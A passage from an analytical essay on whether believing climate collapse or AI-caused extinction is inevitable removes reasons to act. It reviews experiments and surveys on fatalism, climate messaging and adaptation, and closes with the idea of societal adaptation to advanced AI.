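A rock fell from the roof of a cave onto the legs of a brigand called Icadius. Cicero supposes that it would have fallen even if Icadius had not been there. Icadius could still have avoided the injury by staying out of the cave, even though he could not have stopped the rock.

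Societal collapse may be similar. Imagine a country of 100 million people that is certain to collapse. A severe collapse would kill 20 million of them and a milder one would kill 2 million. Suppose that the chance of a severe collapse is 60% if the world's emissions continue and 40% if governments cut them. The average number of deaths, in millions, is:

- If emissions continue: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.8
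- If governments cut emissions: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2

The cuts save 3.6 million lives on average in this one country, even though collapse is certain with or without them. The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever emissions affect how bad the collapse is.

Emissions cuts do little to change the climate over the following ten years, so if collapse came within that time, they would mainly help the survivors, who would have to grow food in the climate that remained. A collapse that shut down industry would also reduce emissions by itself, leaving less for deliberate cuts to achieve. Both points weaken the case for cuts if collapse is near, but neither eliminates it.

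Bendell accepts this kind of reasoning when he discusses ordinary adaptation, such as irrigation for small farms and better drainage in cities. He says some may consider it too little, too late, but that if it "reduces some harm temporarily, that will help people".

Human extinction can't be made less severe, but it can come earlier or later. Even if AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, delaying it by a year would give billions of people another year of life. People's reasons to act therefore depend on exactly what is inevitable.

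| What is inevitable, whatever anyone does | Reasons this removes | Reasons it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will eventually build superintelligence | To try to prevent it for ever | To delay it, align it and prepare defences |
| Superintelligence will kill everyone if anybody builds it | To work on alignment and defences | To prevent or delay it |
| Both of these | To try to prevent extinction | To delay it |
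| Both, on a fixed date | To try to prevent or delay extinction | To live well and look after other people until then |
| Societies will collapse | To try to prevent collapse | To make it later, milder or fairer |

Yampolskiy's claim is close to the second row. MIRI's claim, however, covers only present methods, so it leaves a reason to look for better ones during a halt. Bendell's claim belongs in the last row, so he can consistently support emissions cuts as long as he doesn't expect them to prevent collapse.

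The table omits forecasts that people will not do what they could do, because such a forecast does not by itself remove any reason to act. It can make a joint effort less promising, as in the example of China and the treaty. But when a book forecasts inaction, the forecast also covers the book's readers, and it would be absurd for a reader to give up flying only if she first predicted that she would.

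### Bendell on striving

Many people in Bendell's own field have resisted his conclusion, telling him that it can't be too late to stop climate change, because otherwise "how would we find the energy to keep on striving for change?" He thinks they are denying a possible truth because they want to go on striving, and that they want to go on because their self-respect depends on it.

He is right that their argument is bad, because a patient's need for hope is no evidence that a cure exists. His example from his time at the conservation charity WWF also shows that organisations can keep striving long after they should have asked whether their efforts were working. WWF wanted all of Britain's imported wood to come from sustainable forests by 1995. Later the aim became "well-managed" forests by 2000, and then people quietly forgot the targets while still talking confidently about solving deforestation.

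A bad motive for believing something doesn't make it false. People may deny that collapse is inevitable because they want to keep striving, and still be correct. Bendell suggests that people who are convinced of imminent extinction may find a story easier to believe if its outcome is certain. That preference could just as well explain a belief in inevitable collapse.

The people Bendell quotes also make the mistake of assuming that if it is too late to stop climate change, there is nothing left to strive for. As the example of the collapsing country shows, there may still be millions of lives to save. Bendell could have reassured them of this without giving up his own conclusion, but he questions their motives instead.

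Bendell is less fair to the critics of a 2017 *New York Magazine* article in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells vividly described what rapid warming could do. Michael Mann warned against presenting "the problem as unsolvable", and the environmental writer Alex Steffen said that dropping the dire truth on "unsupported readers" produces fear, not action. Bendell complains that such critics discussed whether to tell the public rather than whether the descriptions were accurate. He is right to separate the two questions, since it would be wrong to reject a finding because it might upset people. But someone who thinks a claim is both unproven and discouraging has good grounds to object to it, and need not be in denial. Experiments can test whether such claims discourage people.

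### Whether despair can lead to better action

Steffen also wrote that "Despair is never helpful". Bendell replies that many wisdom traditions have a place for despair. People who have lost a loved one, or learned that they are dying, sometimes describe hopelessness as a necessary step towards seeing themselves and the world differently. He also draws on the philosopher Jonathan Lear's study of Native Americans whom the United States moved onto reservations. Some of their chiefs tried to imagine what values their people would need in a life they did not yet understand. Lear calls this "radical hope" because it is hope for a future good that people cannot yet describe.

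The word "never" makes Steffen's claim easy to refute. A dying patient who accepts that no treatment will cure her may stop a painful one and spend the time with her family. Despair helps her because it is accurate and lets her put her effort where it makes a difference. If the diagnosis is wrong, the same despair could kill her. Whether despair helps therefore depends on whether the outcome is beyond her control, so the fact that it sometimes helps is no evidence that collapse is inevitable. Doctors can base a terminal diagnosis on thousands of earlier patients, but nobody has seen a global industrial civilisation collapse.

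Bendell partly accepts this limit. He adds that indigenous peoples today should have support in fighting oppression, so that they are not forced to discover radical hope in the same way. In other words, people should fight while they can still win and turn to radical hope only once they have lost. Dupuy's proposal to treat a catastrophe as certain to avert it also makes sense only if it can still be averted.

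Bendell's own change of career is better evidence for the narrower claim that giving up on a method is often useful because it frees people to try another. He came to think that small voluntary steps by companies could not deal with climate change, so he stopped studying corporate sustainability and began to work on local currencies and on helping communities meet more of their own needs. People can reach the same conclusion about companies without believing that collapse is inevitable, and it might lead them to campaign for much stronger laws. Soares also changed methods when he shifted his effort from research to raising awareness.

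## Whether belief in inevitability makes people give up: the evidence

Michael Mann thinks people who come to believe it is too late will stop trying. In his 2021 book, he wrote that doomism "arguably poses a greater threat to climate action than outright denial" (quoted in *Navigating the climate change minefield*, 2024). In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The New Climate War*, he says the belief takes away people's sense of agency and "potentially" leads to the same inaction as denial. He also told Scientific American that fossil fuel interests spread despair as one of several ways to delay action.

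In Sustainability by Numbers' *Climate deniers and climate doomers are more alike*, data scientist Hannah Ritchie writes without qualification that deniers and doomers "achieve the same thing: inaction". She illustrates this with a diagram but gives no data. Commenters asked for data and pointed out that many so-called doomers still work on reducing harm, and even on mitigation.

Mann and Ritchie are right only if doomist messages convince people that action is useless and this belief makes them do less.

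### A severe threat and an unstoppable one

Most experiments on frightening messages about climate change test warnings that a catastrophe could happen, so they can't show how people react when they hear that one is inevitable. Both messages are frightening, but only the second gives people a reason to give up. In the same way, a smoker has a reason to go on smoking if he is told that his lungs are past saving, but not if he is told that cigarettes could kill him.

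According to a psychological theory called the extended parallel process model, people who feel threatened will try to reduce the danger if they believe they can, and will otherwise try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject. *An application of the extended parallel process model to protective behaviors* offers some support from a survey of about 800 South Koreans during the COVID-19 pandemic. People kept their distance from others more if they thought that distancing worked and that they were able to do it. Believing that the disease was severe made no clear difference. But the survey can't show whether the belief or the behavior came first, since people who were already keeping their distance had a motive to believe that it worked.

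### Two experiments from the first weeks of the pandemic

The closest thing to a test of Mann's claim is a COVID-19 study, Hayes and Clerk's *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). They surveyed 1,025 US residents online on 27 March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 851 who passed their checks. Two groups each read a different opinion piece. Both pieces opened with the same paragraph, which called the virus a killer and said it would probably kill hundreds of thousands more people. One then argued that the virus was unstoppable, that a vaccine was 18–24 months away, and that it would be better to let the disease run its course. The other argued that social distancing had worked in China and South Korea and would buy time for a vaccine. A third group read nothing.

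Everyone then answered questions about fatalism, such as whether there was any point in trying to stop the virus, and about their support for precautions, mainly their plans to stay away from other people. The table shows how much each message changed the average answer compared with reading nothing, measured in *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Message | Fatalism | Support for precautions |
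|---|---|---|
| The virus is unstoppable | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| Distancing works | −0.22 | +0.21 |

These effects are small. A *d* of 0.17 means the average reader of the "unstoppable" piece was more fatalistic than about 57% of the people who read nothing, compared with 50% if the piece had no effect.

The piece made readers slightly more fatalistic but no less willing to take precautions, even though its author openly recommended giving up. Hayes and Clerk think two opposing effects cancelled out. More fatalistic people supported precautions much less (a correlation of −0.78), so the rise in fatalism should have lowered support. After accounting for this effect, they found that the message seemed to raise support by about the same amount, perhaps because some readers resented being told to give up. They looked for personality traits that predicted how a reader would react but found none.

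This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimated fall in support due to fatalism was not quite statistically significant. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fatalism questions were partly about whether social distancing was a good way to fight the virus. Anyone who said no was bound to score low on plans to practise it. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest fall in support of up to about 0.17 on the same scale.

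Comparing the two messages is more useful for deciding what to tell the public. Readers of the hopeful message supported precautions more than readers of the fatalistic one, by about 0.21, although both groups had read the same paragraph about the danger. That favours Mann's advice to tell people that action works, but it doesn't show that telling them it doesn't work makes them do less than they otherwise would.

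*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger experiment, run in the same week with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers told one group that a person with the virus typically infects two others, and told another group that the number is five. Both figures came from real studies. Participants' own estimates averaged 28 beforehand. Afterwards they averaged 21 in the first group and 26 in the second.

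People who heard the higher figure were slightly less willing to take precautions. Among those who heard "two", about 93% said they would avoid meeting people at high risk over the next week, and 94% said they would do so for a week two months later. These shares were 2.3 and 2.6 percentage points lower among those who heard "five". Willingness to wash hands frequently two months later was 98% in the "two" group and 1.3 points lower in the "five" group. There was no clear effect on working from home.

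Akesson and his colleagues call this the "fatalism effect", and explain it with a simple model. Suppose *p* is the chance of catching the virus even if you keep away from your friends, for example while buying food, and *q* is the chance that your friends would give it to you. If the two risks are independent, the benefit of keeping away is:

(p + q − pq) − p = q(1 − p)

A more infectious virus raises both *p* and *q*. If they rise from 2% and 10% to 10% and 30%, the benefit of keeping away grows from about 10 percentage points to 27. If they then rise to 80% and 90%, the benefit falls to 18 points, and if *p* reaches 100%, it disappears. On this model, bad news first encourages people to take precautions and later discourages them, as they come to think they will be infected anyway.

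This experiment tested the effect of a bigger threat. Some participants may have taken that threat to be unavoidable, but none of them read that the virus was unstoppable. The effect was also tiny compared with how many people were willing to act. The average participant still believed that one patient infected more than 20 others, several times the true number, yet more than nine in ten planned to protect people at high risk. Both experiments measured plans, not behaviour, and took place when precautions were new and most people expected them to be short. Fatalism might matter more after a year of lockdowns, or after 30 years of climate summits.

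### Climate messages: sharing is easier to change than effort

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One, often called the "doom and gloom" message, aimed to arouse negative emotions. Its effects depended on what the researchers then asked people to do.

This message was the most effective at getting people to share climate information on social media, raising sharing by 12.1%. None of the 11 messages, including this one, reduced support for policies such as carbon taxes. Having participants write a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6%.

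In the last test, which took more effort, participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each page they finished. People in the "doom and gloom" group seem to have planted fewer trees than people who had read an unrelated literary passage.

This result is weak evidence that gloom makes people give up. It fits Mann's view in that people passed on the bad news but did less about it. However, three other exercises also seemed to reduce tree planting, including the letter to a future generation, which is not a message of despair. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained and five other messages appeared to increase planting. Arousing negative emotions is also different from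 telling people that nothing can be done.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. The researchers submitted their plan to the journal before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Six messages shifted several attitudes by 1–4 percentage points, with little difference between the parties. None increased donations to environmental causes.

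This result is discouraging for campaigners, but it should also make people cautious about blaming doomers. If even the best-known encouraging messages don't make people donate more, a single gloomy message probably won't make them donate much less. Mann and Ritchie worry about years of exposure to despair, which a few-minute experiment can't reproduce.

A third large project, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), tested 17 ways of encouraging public, political and financial support for climate action on 31,324 US residents. The Stanford Daily reported the result under the headline *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). A commentary in Resilience draws on research on persuasion to argue similarly that there are "very serious downsides to doomerism" and that appeals to fear work only if they also make people feel able to act.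 But as in the COVID-19 experiment, positive messages can help even if negative ones do no harm.

Mann co-wrote a study that complicates his account. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 exercises on 7,624 US adults. If people do little because they think their actions are useless, showing them that the actions work should make them do more. Exercises that explained how much various actions cut emissions convinced people that those actions had more impact, but did not consistently make them more willing to act. The most effective exercises asked people to think about the future. For example, some participants imagined a bad future that could result from failing to deal with climate change, and others imagined a good one that could result from action.

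The experiment presented the bad future as a conditional warning, so nobody had to imagine an inevitable one. The information about impact also concerned personal choices, such as driving less. A person can accept that driving less cuts emissions and still believe that the world is past saving. So this experiment doesn't refute Mann, but it does suggest that people need more than a belief that their actions work.

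*Navigating the climate change minefield* describes an experiment on doomism. The researchers gave Americans who believed in climate change a short article that called it a "cliff edge", a "minefield" or just an "issue", and analysed the answers of about 1,200. Readers of either metaphor thought it more likely that the United States could avoid the worst than readers of the "issue" version did, provided that the article also described people as doing something about it. The researchers had expected that alarming metaphors might promote despair. The cliff-edge article, which left readers slightly more hopeful than a plainer text, also gave a conditional warning, of disaster "if we do not lower emissions soon". The researchers did not measure whether readers then did more about climate change.

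### Hope, fear and dread

If despair makes people give up, hopeful people should be more engaged. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023) combines 46 studies of hope and *climate engagement*, which covers action, plans to act, support for policies and looking for information. More hopeful people were slightly more engaged. The correlation was 0.18, which means that differences in hope account for about 3% of the differences in engagement.

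The kind of hope people had mattered more. Hope about being able to take action correlated with engagement at 0.40, while hope based on the belief that climate change is not a real problem correlated at −0.40. A campaigner who cheers people up by playing down the danger could make them less active.

Correlations can't show that hope causes action, because taking action may also make people hopeful. The experiments in the same analysis are better evidence. Messages designed to raise hope increased engagement only slightly (*d* = 0.08). Messages that society can still deal with climate change, the direct opposite of doomism, had an effect of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Messages about what individuals could do had a somewhat larger effect, 0.18, but only two studies tested them. Nearly all the experiments measured engagement immediately afterwards, and only one of the 46 studies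 looked at climate activists, whose engagement has the most room to fall.

*Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, 2026) separates emotions that most researchers group together. Gradidge asked 418 people in Britain how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, what they thought about the climate, and what they did about it. People who felt more fear supported climate policies more, and people who felt more dread supported them less. This fits the idea that people respond to a danger they can still escape but freeze when they expect it to arrive.

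But helplessness, the emotion closest to fatalism, did not predict support for policies, and none of the ten emotions predicted action. Participants were reporting their general mood, which might have had nothing to do with the climate. The finding about dread needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### How many people think it is too late, and what they do

There are few good figures on this. In the metaphor experiment, 58% of participants rated the United States' chance of avoiding the worst climate change as low, and 51% doubted that their own actions could help. The researchers counted people as doomists if they thought the problem urgent and gave a low answer to either question. This definition is much looser than Mann's, since it would include a discouraged but hard-working campaigner.

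The researchers also cite two older American surveys. In one, from 2018, more people said that humans can't deal with global warming than denied that it was happening. In the other, from 2019, more opponents of climate action gave doomist reasons than sceptical ones. This is the best survey evidence for Ritchie's claim that the two beliefs have the same result. But people who dislike climate policies for other reasons, such as the cost, may find it convenient to say "it's too late anyway".

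The 2019 French poll, in which 65% expected their civilisation to collapse, didn't separate people who thought collapse unavoidable from those who merely expected it. The same problem affects questions about AI. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of respondents agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. Since the two figures total 105.1%, at least 5% of respondents agreed with both. They may have answered carelessly or meant that people could control AI but probably won't.

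*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 US adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues. Nearly a third of the participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. Each participant considered one group of global risks, such as environmental disasters, nuclear war or technological dangers including unregulated AI. Those who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget on the problem.

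Belief about the cause also mattered. People who thought God or another supernatural force would end the world were less willing to support extreme measures, while those who blamed humans took the risks more seriously. The belief that God will end the world is about as close to an unconditional claim as a survey is likely to find, so this is some evidence that people do less about a catastrophe they think humans can't control. But religious belief differs from climate doomism in many other ways. For example, many believers look forward to what comes afterwards.

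Billet says in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* that dread of a climate apocalypse "undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change". His survey doesn't show this, and its main result points the other way, since it linked expecting the end with favouring drastic action. But the survey measured opinions, and supporting martial law in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice. It also can't show whether expecting the end makes people favour drastic action, or whether anxious people tend to do both.

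Evidence about people who believe in societal collapse is mostly anecdotal. The readers of Bendell's paper who joined Extinction Rebellion or a Deep Adaptation group clearly haven't given up on everything. But readers who did give up would not have joined a group or spoken to a journalist, so the anecdotes can't show how common each reaction is. Ritchie's claim is still too sweeping, since at least some people who think collapse is inevitable go on to demand emissions cuts.

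### Warnings about AI

Research on the effects of AI extinction warnings has hardly begun. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

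For the main question, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Their estimates are therefore conditional, like MIRI's 90% estimate. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

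The share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People who had concluded that extinction was unavoidable would have had little reason to agree. This is mildly encouraging for MIRI, whose strategy depends on frightening people without making them give up.

This is still weak evidence, because there was no comparison group, most of the audience agreed with Soares about the priority before he spoke, and he helped write up the results of his own talk. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether people thought anything could be done, or check later whether anyone had acted. Specialists may also be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles about safety became slightly more concerned, but the change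 was too small to be sure of.

The belief that AI is inevitable led at least one US senator to dismiss the idea of slowing its development. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which people from the industry often spoke as though nobody could stop AI from developing. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that various experts wanted to slow its development, but he considered this unfeasible.

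This looks like the process Mann describes, in someone with the power to propose laws. But Blumenthal might have rejected a pause for other reasons, even if he had thought one possible. One senator's reasoning also doesn't show how common the reaction is. The effect on company executives could be different. If Fisher and Severini are right, executives who think superintelligence is coming anyway give up on preventing it and work harder to build it first.

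### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published experiment appears to compare a conditional warning of catastrophe with an unconditional one, for either climate change or AI. Hayes and Clerk came closest, but their fatalistic article also told people they would be better off giving up. *Wired to fail?* describes an experiment planned for spring 2026. Some participants would read that human psychology makes people incapable of responding to climate change, and others would read about successful climate campaigns. The researchers would measure fatalism, support for policies and plans to act. The experiment would test the claim that people's *inaction* is inevitable, which is closer to the collapsologists' forecast than to Bendell's original claim about the climate.

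A better test would give each participant one of four texts. Three would describe the same catastrophe in the same words. The first of these would add nothing, the second would add that the catastrophe will happen unless governments take a particular step, and the third would add that it will happen even if they take that step, because it is too late. The fourth text would be about something unrelated. The second and third texts should name the same step so that both groups learn about it. None of the texts should advise readers how to respond.

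Half the participants would read about climate change and half about superintelligence, which makes eight groups. Afterwards the researchers would ask how likely the catastrophe is if governments act and if they don't, to check that readers had understood the difference. They would also give everyone a few dollars to keep or donate, either to a group working on prevention or to one helping people cope with disasters. They should repeat the questions a month later, because a short-lived effect would matter little.

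The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of effect the researchers want to detect. For the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the 5% significance level), it is roughly:

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect as large as the rise in fatalism that Hayes and Clerk found (0.17) would take about 540 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 1,570 per group, or around 12,500 in all, slightly fewer than Voelkel and his colleagues recruited.

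Mann's claim predicts that people who read "it is too late" will give less to prevention than people who read only about how bad the catastrophe would be. If those two groups gave the same amount and people who read an "unless" warning gave more, conditional warnings would be worth using, but doomers would not be doing the damage he fears. People who read "it is too late" might give less to prevention but just as much overall, because they gave more to helping people cope. Ritchie would be wrong to call that inaction, although it would do nothing to stop the catastrophe.

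## Preparing for catastrophe or preventing it

People who decide it is too late to prevent a catastrophe may still give time and money to help others cope with it. That makes sense for a societal collapse, whose survivors will need food, medicine and shelter, but not for human extinction.

The average loss from a possible catastrophe is its probability, P, times the loss if it happens, L. Prevention lowers P and adaptation lowers L. Suppose a collapse would kill 10 million people in some country. A campaign for emissions cuts would lower its probability by five percentage points. The same money spent on grain stores would cut the deaths to 9 million. On average, the two options save:

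- Campaign: 0.05 × 10 million = 500,000 lives
- Grain stores: P × 1 million lives

The stores save more lives than the campaign if P is above 50%, and at 90% they save 900,000. A pessimist can therefore have good reason to move money from prevention to adaptation without being a fatalist, since the campaign is still as effective as before. If the catastrophe is extinction, the stores save nobody whatever P is, so growing pessimism is never a reason to switch to them.

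In practice, the choice between preparing and preventing is less clear-cut. UNEP already considers 1.5°C of warming unavoidable, so countries have to adapt to at least that much, but adaptation gets harder as the planet warms. Coral reefs, for example, shelter coasts from waves. According to the OECD (2021), 70–90% of reefs will disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C. A town that loses its reef needs other protection, and building a sea wall emits a lot of carbon. Societies can also adapt to the many AI harms that people survive, such as fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs.

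### How much weight to give adaptation

Climate pessimists disagree about how to divide effort between adaptation and prevention. Nordgren (2021), in *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change*, places Bendell and the American writer Roy Scranton at the pessimistic extreme. To Nordgren, both seem to put adaptation first, although Bendell still wants emissions cuts. Scranton mainly means cultural adaptation, which he calls "learning to die".

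Two less extreme pessimists in Nordgren's survey give adaptation and mitigation equal weight. Brian Heatley, who works at a British green think tank, considers dangerous climate change by 2100 "all but inevitable" and wants countries to secure their food and energy supplies. The philosopher Thom Brooks thinks people cannot prevent an eventual environmental catastrophe but can influence how bad it is. He therefore rejects the search for a permanent solution and expects people to keep readjusting. Heatley and Brooks don't claim that society will collapse soon, so they can explain more easily than Bendell why mitigation still deserves half the effort.

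Rupert Read, the philosopher who edited the Deep Adaptation anthology with Bendell, thinks collapse is likely but not certain. In *This Civilisation is Finished*, a 2019 book of conversations with Samuel Alexander, he describes three possible futures. Civilisation may collapse completely, collapse but leave the seeds of a successor, or transform itself fast enough to avoid collapse. The present civilisation ends in all three, which explains the title, but in the last one it ends because people deliberately replace it with something better.

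Read supports preparing for collapse as a kind of insurance, while trying to make the insurance unnecessary. He calls the second task *transformative adaptation*, meaning changes that protect people from climate damage, reduce emissions and alter the way society works. A town that raises its sea wall protects itself without changing how its residents live. If it restores a salt marsh instead, the marsh weakens the waves and stores carbon, and residents who manage it together may gain more control over their land.

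Where such projects exist, they lower both P and L, so nobody has to choose between prevention and adaptation. They also partly avoid the problem of waiting for other countries, because the town gets its flood protection whatever anyone else does. But a marsh needs space that a city centre may not have, and one town's marsh does almost nothing for the world's climate. The transformation of a whole society that Read wants would require the political change that Bendell and the collapsologists no longer expect, and he still has to show where the support for it would come from.

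### What climate strikers wanted

De Moor (2022), in *Prioritizing adaptation and mitigation in the climate movement*, explains that many activists regard talk of adaptation as fatalistic, or as a technological excuse for avoiding radical emissions cuts. To find out what ordinary protesters thought, he used a survey of 2,344 people who joined the Global Climate Strike in September 2019. Fridays for Future, the movement that grew out of Greta Thunberg's school strike, organised the protests. Researchers in 11 European cities, New York and Sydney chose marchers by a systematic rule, such as every tenth person, and invited them to answer questions online.

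Respondents were asked what the government should do if it had to prioritize limited resources. About 51% wanted equal priority for reducing climate change and protecting people from effects such as floods, drought and forest fires, 45% put reducing climate change first, and 2% put protection first. The rest had no opinion. The question used these descriptions in place of the words "mitigation" and "adaptation", respectively.

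De Moor then compared the people who put mitigation first with everyone who gave adaptation at least equal priority. The second group had less hope that policies could address climate change. Each one-point increase in hope on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of giving adaptation at least equal priority by 0.906, which would lower a 50% chance to about 47.5%. The groups did not clearly differ on a more general measure of hope, about whether people can deal with climate change even if things look bleak.

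The second group was also more reluctant to accept the costs of far-reaching climate action. The table gives the odds ratio for each step towards agreement with three statements, and the model's predicted probability for people at either end of the scale.

| Statement | Odds ratio per step | Chance of giving adaptation at least equal priority: strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
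| Governments should do what climate scientists say even if most people object | 0.82 | 68% | 50% |
| The environment should come first even if growth slows and some jobs go | 0.73 | 77% | 50% |
| Emissions cuts may make social welfare worse | 0.86 | 61% | 46% |

The 77% in the second row depends on a handful of people and on the model's assumption of a steady trend, because fewer than 1% of the strikers strongly disagreed with that statement. Most strikers agreed or strongly agreed, and between those two answers the chance falls from about 58% to 50%. Many people who wanted very radical action also wanted equal priority for adaptation.

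De Moor suggests that some activists don't want to change society too radically, so they accept certain climate effects as inevitable and prepare for them. That is plausible, but respondents were surveyed only once, so the results can't show which attitude came first. Someone might lose hope in climate policy and turn to adaptation, or they might live through a flood, decide that protection is urgent, and then notice how little governments are doing. The model's factors together explained little of the difference between respondents (a pseudo-R² of 0.04). Some respondents may also have picked the middle option because they disliked having to choose.

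The survey offers little support for the idea that fatalism drives people towards adaptation. De Moor also measured whether respondents thought citizens could influence politics, and found no clear link between that belief and their priorities. But people who had given up on politics were unlikely to attend a march, and 91% of respondents said they had come to put pressure on politicians. The survey therefore can't show how many people had already left the movement to prepare for collapse. It also covered only a few cities in rich countries, and took place before the pandemic and several years of severe floods and fires.

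The results are discouraging for Read because the strikers most open to adaptation were somewhat less willing to transform society. But the question described adaptation as protection from floods, drought and fires, without specifying how governments would provide it. Some strikers who rejected adaptation with a bigger sea wall in mind might have supported using a marsh for flood protection instead.

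### Whether learning about adaptation weakens support for emissions cuts

People who oppose talk of adaptation often fear what economists call *moral hazard* and psychologists call *risk compensation*. Someone with fire insurance may be less careful with candles, and someone who expects flood defences may care less about emissions. But a plan to protect your street from flooding could instead convince you that the danger is real and close, and make you more willing to pay to reduce it. Researchers call this *risk salience*.

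Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, tested both ideas with a news article about an irrigation technology. Some participants read that it would help farmers cope with drought, others that it would reduce emissions, and others only that it was efficient. Political moderates who read about drought gave climate change a higher priority and were more supportive of subsidising the technology than moderates who read the other versions. A second experiment didn't reproduce this result. Neither experiment gave any sign that discussing adaptation reduces support for mitigation.

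Other experiments have also had mixed results, without the harm campaigners feared. Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, describe an experiment in which people who answered questions about rising seas and local defences became more willing to cut their own emissions. In two of five experiments across four countries, attitudes to mitigation improved when people thought about adaptation first.

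Byfuglien and colleagues ran an experiment with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers on cover crops, which growers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One group watched a 90-second video about how cover crops could make their own farms more resilient to climate change. A second group watched a video about how widespread planting could help limit climate change, and a third watched no video. Everyone then rated their support for a national agreement to cut emissions from farming.

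| Group | Supported the agreement | Average support (1–7) | Later applied for a cover-crop subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation video | 75% | 4.92 | 15.6% |
| Mitigation video | 66% | 4.80 | 16.8% |
| No video | 54% | 4.47 | 15.4% |

Farmers who watched the adaptation video supported the agreement more than those who watched nothing, the opposite of what moral hazard predicts. The video also made them more worried about local effects of climate change, as risk salience predicts. But the result for support is weaker than it looks, because average support before anyone watched a video was already 4.8 in the adaptation group and 4.5 in the group that watched nothing. That difference could easily have arisen by chance, but it is about two-thirds as large as the difference afterwards.

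About half the farmers said they intended to plant cover crops, but only 16% applied for the subsidy that autumn, and neither video made a difference (last column of the table). Cover crops store carbon as well as protecting soil, so farmers had no reason to think of them as a substitute for cutting emissions. An air conditioner or a sea wall, which stores no carbon, would be a harder test of whether people treat preparation as a substitute for prevention.

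These experiments are fairly good evidence that talking about adaptation doesn't make people abandon mitigation. *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe* combined surveys of 27,910 people in nine European countries and also found that respondents supported both. But people who have paid for protection may respond differently from people who have only read about it.

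People facing a shared danger can usually contribute to a public solution or leave it to others. Malthouse and Koch (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, study situations where people can also buy protection for themselves. Suppose ten households could stop a flood by building a dam for 40 units of money, or 4 each, but any household could instead build a wall around its own house for 6. If three households build walls, the other seven can still build the dam for about 5.7 each. If a fourth does too, the remaining six would have to pay about 6.7 each, so they would do better to build walls as well. Each household then pays 6 instead of 4, or is flooded if it can't afford 6.

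The problem in this example can arise without anyone becoming less worried about floods, so an experiment on attitudes wouldn't detect it. It is most likely when the people with the most money and influence can protect themselves. Douglas Rushkoff's wealthy acquaintances, who wanted to know how to control their guards after a collapse, are an extreme case. A public flood barrier doesn't have this effect, at least within the area it protects, because it can't protect the rich without protecting everyone else. Governments that want adaptation without losing support for mitigation therefore have a reason to pay for shared defences rather than leave people to buy their own.

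### Adapting to advanced AI

The idea of adaptation in AI policy came partly from climate policy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of reducing harm. Governments and companies can change which AI systems people develop and who can use them, much as climate mitigation reduces emissions at their source. Or they can take the systems and their spread as given and change the rest of society so that the systems do less damage.

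Bernardi and colleagues want more work on adapting to dangerous AI systems because they expect restrictions on developing and spreading them to become less effective. As training gets cheaper, smaller developers can build dangerous systems, and a halt would be harder to enforce. People can also steal a model, or cheaply remove its safeguards once they have its weights. Restrictions may also limit beneficial uses, since a model that knows too little virology to help a terrorist may be less useful to a medical student.

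"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm from AI as a chain of events. Someone develops a system, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. People can adapt at each of the last three stages, by *avoiding* the dangerous use, *defending* against the initial harm, or *remedying* its effects.

A criminal gang might use AI to break into hospital computers and demand a ransom. International police cooperation could make the attempt riskier, which is avoidance. Hospitals could use AI themselves to find and repair flaws in their software, which is defence. If the gang still gets in, spare systems and a practised repair plan could keep patients safe, which is a remedy.

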